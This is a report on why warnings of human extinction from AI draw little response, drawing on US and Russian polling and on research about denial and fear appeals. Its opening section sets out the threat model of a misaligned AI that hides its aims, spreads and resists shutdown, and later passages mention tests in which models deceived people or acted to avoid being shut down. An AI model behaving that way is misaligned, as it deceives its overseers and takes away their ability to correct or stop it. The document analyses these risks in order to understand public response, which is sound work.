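# Why warnings of human extinction from AI draw so little response: the psychological and cultural explanations

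## The danger people report and the response so far

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems, especially ones that escape human control, kill all humans. People who worry about it mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their staff) are still trying to reach human level and go beyond it, even though several of their leaders have said in public that the result could end humanity. In some surveys, a majority of Americans report the same fear.

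Psychologists, economists and people inside AI companies have offered explanations for why people do so little about a danger they say they see. Some explanations are about individuals, who may push away an unbearable thought or feel little for a number as large as eight billion. Others are about social situations, in which nobody wants to look foolish or is sure of the right words. Still others are about the money and rivalry that drive developers, or how slowly governments act. Another view is that there is little to explain, because the warnings are mistaken or too uncertain to act on.

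The case for fear begins with how developers make AI models. They train a model on enormous amounts of data, reward the outputs they like and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour in code. These tests do not yet show what a model would aim at once it was more capable than its testers. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no off switch, so a system with the wrong aim would tend to conceal it, spread and resist shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists these among the paths that researchers fear, along with AI improving AI faster than humans can understand or contain. It also lists misuse, since powerful AI could help people design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and joined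 its board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and thinks that most people could then die. Other researchers reject one or more steps of this argument.

### How the warning became public

For decades, mostly specialists worried about this. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research on neural networks made the present systems possible. The statement gave no probability, date or proposal,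 which probably helped to attract signatures but also meant that signing it committed nobody to any particular action.

A more specific warning came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on the social network X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The post accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views, by Axios' count. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

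Hubinger's number was new to most of the people who read it, though not to his field. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, has gone as high as 20%. Amodei's figure of 25% is often set beside these, but he gave it for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. The estimates also differ in the period they cover. Hubinger's covers a decade, while Axios gives no period for the others. All of them are the judgements of well-placed people, since there are no past cases to count. They do establish that by the autumn of 2026 people inside the companies were saying publicly, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone.

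In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that the major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This makes it hard to explain the gap in the United States by saying that people haven't heard the warnings.

### What people tell pollsters

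The fullest of the surveys that followed is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It surveyed 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet. Asked about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

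Quinnipiac's release refers to systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, a phrase that hedges twice, and the figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned." Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly give that answer, and so could someone who had never thought about the matter until the pollster raised it. The 38% who chose "very concerned" are a better guide to how many people strongly fear this.

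Respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, by 86% to 9%. Asked which of four options came closest to their own view of what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. This support can't all be attributed to extinction risk, because a voter may want safety standards because of fraud, weapons or jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% named humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves. The 33% comes from Quinnipiac's release, though some press accounts give a higher number. Most people who named a fear were therefore less worried about AI escaping human control, which is central to the experts' argument, than about people using it to do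 harm.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similar results from a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, hope that AI will bring scientific advances, and want to slow its development without stopping it.

Politico's poll of the same week covered extinction more directly. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for it from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that only 22% in the same poll saw a very small risk or none. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders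 who warn of human deaths believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The 17% corresponds to more than 40 million adults, far more than any movement against AI has drawn. Either very many people hold a terrifying belief and do nothing about it, or a good part of them were expressing a mood when they answered the poll. Polls alone cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters for the rest of this report, because an explanation of why believers fail to act is of little use if few people held the belief.

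Concern on this scale also predates the autumn of 2026. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, while 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles, which reports these figures, adds that 85% of those in the same survey who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

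In Russia, the polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, and asked whether fears that AI may slip out of human control as it develops further are more justified or more exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, a total of 59%, which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60%". About 31% thought them exaggerated. The question concerned control, and a person can expect to lose control of a technology without expecting to die of it. The share who thought the fears justified rose steadily with age, from 49% among those under 30 to 68% among those over 60. In the United States, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people of 60 and over in a poll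 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Majorities in both countries tell pollsters that they worry, but the difference in age patterns is a reason to be wary of any explanation that rests on a fixed trait of the young or the old.

### How the wording changes the answer

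The share of Americans who fear human extinction from AI varies with how polls ask about it. Across polls, 73% are at least somewhat concerned, 63% see at least a moderate risk, and 53% think AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate a series of possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the shares who saw a high risk of the other consequences: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality.

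The list format may matter as much as the phrase "high risk". People asked about extinction alone have only their own sense of alarm to go by. People who must also rate hacking and job losses can compare the risks, and they rank extinction last of the five. One American in three still calls it a high risk, but that is well short of three in four. Party differences also change with the wording. In the ABC poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%), whereas the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that it was almost certain were evenly split between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters.

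Pollsters have been asking about the pace of AI development for longer. Three months after the one-sentence statement, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the pace for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. Vox reported the results in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three more polls date from 2025. Verasight published *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Bryson Gillette produced *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and published its own account as *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Fox News released the third poll in December. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* gives the sample and dates of the AP-NORC poll of September 2026.

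| Poll | Choice before respondents | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Vox |
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure | Verasight |
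| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible | Future of Life Institute |
| Fox News, December 2025, registered voters | Careful or rapid development | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Fox News |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Express Tribune |
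| Reuters and Ipsos, to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Interfax |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Four options for US companies, stopping and slowing among them | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |

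Support for a halt falls from 67% to 48% to 30% across three of these rows, and the wording accounts for much of the drop. Verasight attributed the proposal to "some experts", called the pause temporary and said what would end it. Politico gave a reason for each side, but its reason for a pause, that AI is good enough already, is one that a person frightened of AI might not share. Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down, and nearly half of the sample did. Many people who endorse a pause when it is the only restraint offered evidently prefer a gentler one. The wish for a slower pace is therefore the more robust finding, and it appears in every row, from well before anyone had heard of Coxon. Fewer people want speed, and their share varies with the options. It was 8% or less in the AI Policy Institute, Bryson Gillette and AP-NORC polls, but about 20% in the Fox News poll, where rapid development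 was the only alternative to careful development. In Politico's poll, which included a reason to continue, 31% would continue for the sake of the benefits.

Polls that ask people whether they agree with a single statement produce the highest numbers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same format, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The Bryson Gillette survey offered a set of alternatives, and 64% chose nearly the same demand. The samples and dates differ, but people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative, and the sponsors of both surveys hoped for a high number. Gallup, which has no such stake, found that 97%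 of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules, but policymakers can learn little from so large a share about which rules people want or what they would give up to have them.

### Belief and salience

The polls so far measure whether people believe the danger is real, or something close to that. They don't measure salience, survey researchers' term for how much an issue matters to people compared with everything else they care about. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation, gave a rough measure of salience.

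The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, as PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for every other subject, including health care, immigration and AI. In the CBS News exit poll (2026), the same two issues came first and second. Both polls are limited as evidence about AI because voters choose only one issue from a list. They can't choose an issue that isn't listed, and someone seriously worried about AI who chooses the economy because they can't pay for groceries is counted only under the economy.

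Other polls point the same way with less ambiguity. In an early September 2026 poll of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University, 61% opposed the construction of data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) notes that the issue was not a priority for most of them, and came behind the economy and foreign policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which came out a day before its AI survey, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. But when Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job on each of seven issues, 16% had no opinion on AI, compared with at most 6% on any of the other six. Most voters want candidates to support stricter guardrails, but a fair number have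 never connected AI to their vote.

The parties may be part of the reason. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, and voters cannot easily punish a politician over an issue when rivals sound alike. So the November results reflect how prominent AI was in that campaign, which is not quite the same as how prominent it is in people's minds.

Americans rank AI high among their fears because of what it might do to institutions they already worry about. In the spring of 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it does every year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) also lists AI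 damaging the environment, replacing people at work and harming personal relationships, all in the top 25. Extinction is not among the fears it reports. Because respondents rated only how frightened they were of each item, their answers don't show what they would trade for safety.

People become much more concerned about AI when it comes to their own town. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they oppose an AI data center in their community, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, and leaders in Connecticut and New York have either approved moratoriums on such construction or spoken against it. Tim Malloy, Quinnipiac's polling analyst, told WSHU that the immediate concerns were the environment, noise and energy (*AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). These concerns would be just as valid if superintelligence were impossible. Still,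 Americans are organising against AI companies and sometimes winning, which their muted response to extinction risk would not lead one to expect.

Some evidence suggests that the September warnings, including a post that drew 110 million views, changed few minds. Quinnipiac found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that could be sampling error. Neither question concerns extinction, and no pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about extinction before and after 8 September.

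### Whose inaction, and what counts as evidence

The gap between the danger people report and the response to it takes different forms for the public, developers and governments, so an explanation that fits one group may not fit another.

A majority of the public would like AI to advance more slowly, yet few people vote, march or change their habits to bring that about. In the ABC poll, half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, and 57% say it is bad for society. Someone who believes both has a reason to keep using a chatbot and no obvious way to address the harm to society alone.

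Many AI developers know the argument for extinction risk as well as anyone, and some put the probability at one in ten, a risk they would never accept from an aircraft. In September, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, and companies have paused some of their own work. But developers are still building AI, and their reasons remain to be explained, since they are neither ignorant of the subject nor distant from it.

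Governments have the power to stop the work but mostly have not tried to use it. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax" and prefers a voluntary agreement with the companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence that has not become law. How a government acts depends on elections, rival states and committee calendars as well as on what its officials privately fear.

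The evidence for why these groups do so little varies in strength. Direct evidence is data on how people respond to AI risk itself, such as the polls above, or an experiment that shows people a warning about AI and records what they do. Most of it records what people say, however, and a poll that measures concern seldom shows what keeps concerned people from acting. Borrowed evidence is research on other subjects, such as climate change, nuclear war, charitable giving or smoke in a waiting room, that writers apply to AI. Some of it comes from careful experiments that have been repeated many times, so it can show that a mechanism is real. Writers who claim that the same mechanism affects how people respond to AI often don't defend that claim.

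In their testimony, the people involved explain their own situations. Coxon says why he left, Hubinger describes what his colleagues believe, and a company head says why he cannot stop alone. They have an inside view that nobody else has, but people often misjudge their own motives, and these speakers have interests at stake. Axios reported that some readers saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing for Anthropic, since the company was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, while others saw it as a public relations blunder. Neither reading changes his estimate, and the post alone is not enough to tell which is right.

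## Denial and the sense that nothing can be done

People who fear extinction from AI often say that everyone else is in denial. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay extract, describes a hypothetical asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of ending humanity. The world would probably rush to deflect it, yet the writer complains that the main responses to AI have been "denial, mockery, and resignation." Denial and resignation call for different remedies, because better evidence might persuade someone who rejects the evidence, but someone who has given up may already understand it very well.

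### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) examined what people do with knowledge they would rather not have, mainly how ordinary people respond to news of torture, famine and massacre. He pictured a couple in London or Toronto who read in the paper, over coffee and croissants, that another thousand people have died in Rwanda, and find an appeal from Amnesty International in the post.

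Cohen distinguished three forms of denial, and Kari Marie Norgaard quotes his definitions in *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank. Literal denial is "the assertion that something did not happen or is not true." In interpretive denial, people admit the facts but give them another meaning, as when military officials call dead civilians "collateral damage." In implicatory denial, people accept the facts and their meaning but push away the psychological, political or moral consequences that would normally follow.

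Someone who hears about tests in which AI models deceived people, and insists that no machine could do that, is in literal denial. Ignorance can look the same. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans what AI can already do, just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can take actions to avoid being shut down. Most of the others had probably never heard of such tests. Literal denial is also a rather poor description of doubts about extinction. The massacres Cohen wrote about had already happened, whereas human extinction is a forecast, and doubting a forecast isn't denying a fact.

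Interpretive denial is easier to find. In a Politico poll, 26% of Americans said that warnings from AI leaders were marketing. They accept that the leaders gave the warnings but reject the obvious meaning. They could be right about some of the leaders, and in those cases they are not denying anything.

The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial about Coxon's resignation, gives a half-joking example of implicatory denial. It predicts that people who hear that AI may kill them will ask AI how to survive, like a smoker who knows the harm and lights another cigarette. The polls fit implicatory denial better than the other two forms. Large majorities say they are worried, so they haven't rejected the danger, and most don't explain it away as marketing, but few of them vote or organise over it.

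A difficulty with this reading is that it assumes people know what they can do about the danger. Cohen called the opposite of denial "acknowledgement", meaning that people get upset and then do something, such as giving money, signing a petition or joining an organisation. The couple at breakfast in his example had a request in front of them, the Amnesty letter. Hardly anyone who worries about AI has received a comparable request, and the one thing pollsters do ask for is support for safety rules, which 86% give. So part of what looks like implicatory denial may only be the lack of an obvious next step.

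Cohen also saw how quickly people can get used to a shocking fact. In the early 1990s he worked on a report for B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, about the torture of Palestinian detainees. Newspapers reproduced drawings of the methods, and people discussed a taboo subject openly. Soon they fell silent again, and Cohen came to think that the public now found torture predictable. He wondered whether, beyond some point, more and better information would have no effect. The polls barely moved after Coxon's post, which raises the same question about AI.

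### A Norwegian town that knew

Norgaard, a sociologist at the University of Oregon, studied implicatory denial by living in a rural community in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby, during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. According to Penguin Random House's page for her book *Living in Denial*, the first snow fell two months late, ice fishing was impossible, and the ski industry had to invest heavily in artificial snow. Newspapers explicitly linked the winter to global warming. Even so, residents wrote no letters to the editor, put no pressure on politicians and burned as much fuel as before.

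The people Norgaard interviewed knew about climate change and cared about it. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from her book, she quotes a high school student, Ingrid, who said that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world." Kjersti, a teacher in her thirties, called thinking in one way and living in another a skill, "an art of living." Others said that they had to sit down and make themselves think about the climate, and that doing so depressed them.

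Norgaard argues that denial in Bygdaby was socially organised, meaning that the community supplied residents with ways of not thinking about the problem. Thinking about climate change brought up fear, guilt and helplessness. It also clashed with how residents saw themselves, since Norwegians take pride in their environmental record and the country was expanding its oil production. Conversational norms made the climate hard to talk about, and showing confusion about it went against local expectations of toughness and self-control. In its review of the book, the Society of Environmental Journalists lists some of the ways residents restored their calm, including stoicism, conscientious recycling, the distractions of shopping and bills, and the thought that at least they weren't as bad as the Americans.

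She also considered a simpler explanation, that Norwegians were calm because they thought somebody was taking care of the problem. Survey data collected by the Norwegian sociologist Ottar Hellevik count against it. The share of Norwegians who doubted that business cleans up promptly after environmental damage rose from 45% in 1995 to about 55% in later surveys. In 2001 only 14% expected the state of the environment to improve, while 31% expected it to get worse. This makes contentment a poor explanation of the silence of Bygdaby's residents, though it doesn't prove that they were in denial.

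Norgaard's evidence is detailed, but it comes from one researcher observing one community. She had no second town where people talked freely about the climate, which could have shown whether talk leads to action. The residents' accounts of why they avoided the subject have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Her paper for the World Bank also reports that most people around the world misunderstood climate science at the time. In a 2001 survey of fifteen countries, Mexicans did best, and only 26% of them named burning fossil fuels as the main cause of warming. Ignorance may therefore have played a larger part elsewhere than it did in Bygdaby. Even so, Norgaard argues in *Implicatory denial* (2017) that the usual remedy of more information will not work, because people's emotional response to the information keeps them from acting.

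Of the feelings Norgaard describes, guilt probably applies least to AI. Eirik, one of her interviewees, felt guilty about driving and flying because his trips added to climate change, but he did not want to deny his wife and children what their friends had. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has less reason to feel guilty, although subscriptions help pay for the next model. AI more directly shares climate change's threat to what sociologists call ontological security, the confidence that oneself and the surrounding world will continue. A father named Bjorn told Norgaard that in a hundred years it might not be possible to live on earth.

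Norgaard drew here on Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied survivors of Hiroshima and then the effects of nuclear weapons on everyone else. Lifton thought that people in the nuclear age lead an absurd "double life": they know that everything they love could vanish in a moment, but carry on with their routines as though it could not. Of the borrowed evidence on denial, this is the closest to extinction from AI, because it concerns a danger that could kill everyone and that ordinary people did not create. If Lifton was right, people who hear warnings about AI have already had decades of practice at ignoring a threat of this kind.

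### Dissonance and motivated reasoning

Norgaard explains how a community keeps a subject at a distance, while two older ideas from psychology concern individuals. In 1957 the American social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash, or when they act against a belief, and that they try to relieve it. He called the discomfort cognitive dissonance. A smoker who learns that smoking kills can relieve it by quitting, but it is easier to doubt the research or decide that the pleasure is worth the risk.

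PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, applies the idea to warnings about AI in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. Most people believe that technology serves them and stays under control, that capable people are in charge, and that they and their children will probably grow old. The news that scientists fear human extinction conflicts with all these beliefs. Changing one's opinion of the scientists is less painful than giving up the beliefs, so listeners conclude that the scientists are in the pay of technology companies, belong to a cult or want attention.

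Motivated reasoning, a broader idea, is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 article made the term standard, argued that people can do this only when they find a justification that seems reasonable to them. In one of her experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were not at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference. Everyone read the same evidence, and only their personal stake in it varied.

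Motivated reasoning about AI risk is easy because no past cases settle the matter and well-qualified experts disagree. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger, perhaps because their salary depends on it or because worrying would keep them awake, can find a respectable argument for doing so. Someone who wants to believe in the danger can too, and critics accuse those who issue the warnings of doing this.

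Yoshua Bengio has described this in himself. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he asked why neither he nor Geoffrey Hinton had thought about the danger earlier. He answered that pride, and the wish to feel good about one's work, make it painful for a researcher to admit that decades of effort may have put humanity in danger. He said he had not wanted to think about it too much, and that others were probably the same.

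Bengio's testimony carries some weight because it does him no credit, and because a leading researcher could easily have found the arguments if he had looked. But he judged his own motives after changing his mind, and he was guessing when he extended that judgement to Hinton. Hinton gave a different reason when he told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That would be an ordinary mistake about timing. Unlike wounded pride, it would also explain why both men became publicly alarmed in the same year, soon after language models had improved sharply. Perhaps pride delayed Bengio until the new models made further delay impossible.

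PauseAI's list has a related weakness. Alongside denial and compartmentalisation (keeping a troubling thought apart from the rest of one's life), it includes the facts that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong and that new technologies have mostly done good. Both can encourage complacency, but they are also arguments against the warnings. A person who finds them persuasive has weighed the warning and rejected it, perhaps wrongly, and we don't need a defence mechanism to explain that.

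### Fear without power

Bengio had spent his life building the technology, and once he admitted his fear, he could do something about it. Most people are not in that position. In 1992 Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of what frightened people do when they see no way to escape a threat. Health campaigners have used it widely since.

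In Witte's model, a person who meets a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. Someone who judges it trivial or remote feels little fear and pays no more attention. Someone who judges it serious becomes afraid, and the fear leads them to consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think it would work and they could do it, they try to control the danger, as when a smoker calls a clinic for help quitting. If they think it wouldn't work or they couldn't do it, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, belittling the warning or getting angry with whoever gave it. A more frightening message can therefore make things worse if it doesn't also give people something they can do.

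Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly on health. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with strong messages about what people could do, and produced the most defensive reactions when those messages were weak. In a larger 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, the warnings had a modest effect in the intended direction, about 0.3 of a standard deviation on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. Warnings worked better when they included a message about effective action, but the team found no circumstances in which they backfired.

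These findings conflict on whether fear without power does harm. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used a stricter method, including only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's power to act, and that measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people's power to act was high. The most cautious conclusion is that frightening people seldom makes them act less, but may do little to change their behaviour unless they have a workable course of action. Warnings that change attitudes but not behaviour would produce polls much like those on AI.

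All of this evidence comes from other subjects, and applying it to AI is a large extrapolation. The experiments mostly concern things one person can do, such as using a condom, getting vaccinated or giving up cigarettes. Nobody can stop superintelligence alone, so the relevant belief for AI would be that people acting together could change what companies and governments do. Few of these experiments examined that belief. Research on climate change is closer to the case of AI. Weber (2015), in *Climate Change Demands Behavioral Change*, writes that the feeling that there is little anyone can do "immobilizes us," and she includes policymakers as well as citizens. Norgaard's paper for the World Bank reports that people stop paying attention to climate change when they realise that it has no easy solution.

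The best direct evidence that Americans think superintelligence is coming whether or not they want it is a survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. In it, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected technical obstacles or governments to prevent it. Since 64% said that nobody should develop it, or not until it is safe and controllable, at least 31% must have held both views. Some of that 31% may expect developers to solve the safety problem first, but a plurality of all respondents thought that developers would build superhuman AI with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years.

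The survey has two weaknesses on this point. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it and that many researchers thought it could follow quickly once AI reached expert level. Some people may have been repeating what they had just read. The institute also released the results alongside a public call it had organised for a ban on superintelligence, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses.

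More important, the survey measured whether people expect superhuman AI, not whether they feel powerless. A person can expect it because they look forward to it, or because they have never considered whether anyone could stop it. A PauseAI page does describe the feeling of powerlessness. Its writer admits to being stressed and anxious while writing it, and says that understanding the danger can be like receiving a cancer diagnosis, with nothing to be done. But the writer is an activist who did find something to do, so the account is weak evidence of how the silent majority feels.

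The survey allows a rough check on Witte's model, because Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how accurately they judged what AI can already do, and high scorers differed from low scorers in ways relevant to the model.

| Respondents' answers | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 48% |
| Want superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 72% | 49% |
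| Expect someone to develop it | 77% | 54% |
| Expect something to prevent it | 15% | 31% |

The better-informed people see more danger and less chance of stopping it, a combination that should lead to avoidance. Yet 59% of them said they often think about the long-term effects of AI, a larger share than in the whole sample, and low scorers were more likely not to have thought about them. The cause could run the other way, since people who dwell on AI will learn more about it. The survey also did not ask whether people had acted on their thoughts. But people who were avoiding the subject to control their fear should not have been thinking about it more than others.

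A better comparison may be between extinction and data centers. Americans who do little about superintelligence do organise against data centers in their own towns. A data center has a site, a permit and a council that can refuse it, so residents can see what action would work and can take it themselves. Witte's model would predict this. But noise and electricity bills are also nearer and more certain than extinction, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Also, if ordinary people really have almost no influence over whether companies build superintelligence, their sense of powerlessness is accurate, and it is unfair to call the resulting inaction a defence against fear.

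### Whether anyone can test for denial

Cohen used "denial" for everything from lying to failing to notice. He conceded that the word's ambiguities were "gross" but never found a better term. According to Hamm (2002), a criminologist who reviewed Cohen's book, someone who denies something may be lying, may be right, or may both know and not know it at the same time, which was the state that interested Cohen most. Anyone who diagnoses denial of extinction risk first has to rule out that the person is right, which nobody can do at present.

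Denial is also too easy to diagnose. In Bygdaby, both doing nothing about the climate and recycling carefully were taken as signs of it. *Climate denial*, a campaign page by Carbon Independent, accuses Friends of the Earth of denial on the grounds that its demands are too weak. PauseAI suggests that those who call AI safety a cult may do so out of fear and denial, which treats disagreement as a symptom. A sceptic can likewise say that protesters march to relieve a private dread and would rather fight an imaginary enemy than face their ordinary troubles. If calm, modest effort, criticism and protest can all be signs of denial, none of them helps us tell who is in denial.

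An experiment could test whether powerlessness drives people to avoid warnings about AI. Everyone would get the same warning, but only half would be offered a credible way to help, and the experimenter would record who reads on, who changes the subject and who gives money. If powerlessness drives avoidance, the people without a remedy should turn away more often, whereas people who are merely unconvinced should behave much the same in both groups. Kunda's coffee experiment could also be adapted by asking AI researchers and scientists from unrelated fields to judge the same study of deceptive behaviour in AI models. If the AI researchers found more fault with it, their stake in the subject could be the reason, but so could their expertise. Psychologists have begun to do something similar for climate change. Carbon Independent cites a 2022 paper by Wullenkord that treats avoidance, the denial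 of guilt and the rationalisation of one's own part as a spectrum and reports that ideology, psychological needs and gender predict where people fall on it.

Cohen thought researchers had collected enough examples of denial. He wanted them to study the minority who take in bad news and act on it, and find out how their circumstances differed. For AI, that would mean comparing people like Coxon with colleagues who had read the same arguments and held similar fears but stayed in their jobs.

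## Why a very large risk can feel small

Cohen and Norgaard describe denial as beginning with a feeling that people push away. According to other explanations, warnings about AI produce little feeling in the first place, because emotion doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a danger.

Evan Hubinger estimates a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. That comes to 800 million expected deaths, about ten times as many people as died in the Second World War. If his estimate is ten times too high, the figure is still 80 million. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes. In this scenario AI either kills everyone or doesn't, so nobody would ever witness 800 million deaths. The number is useful for comparing dangers, but it doesn't describe an event that anyone could picture or mourn.

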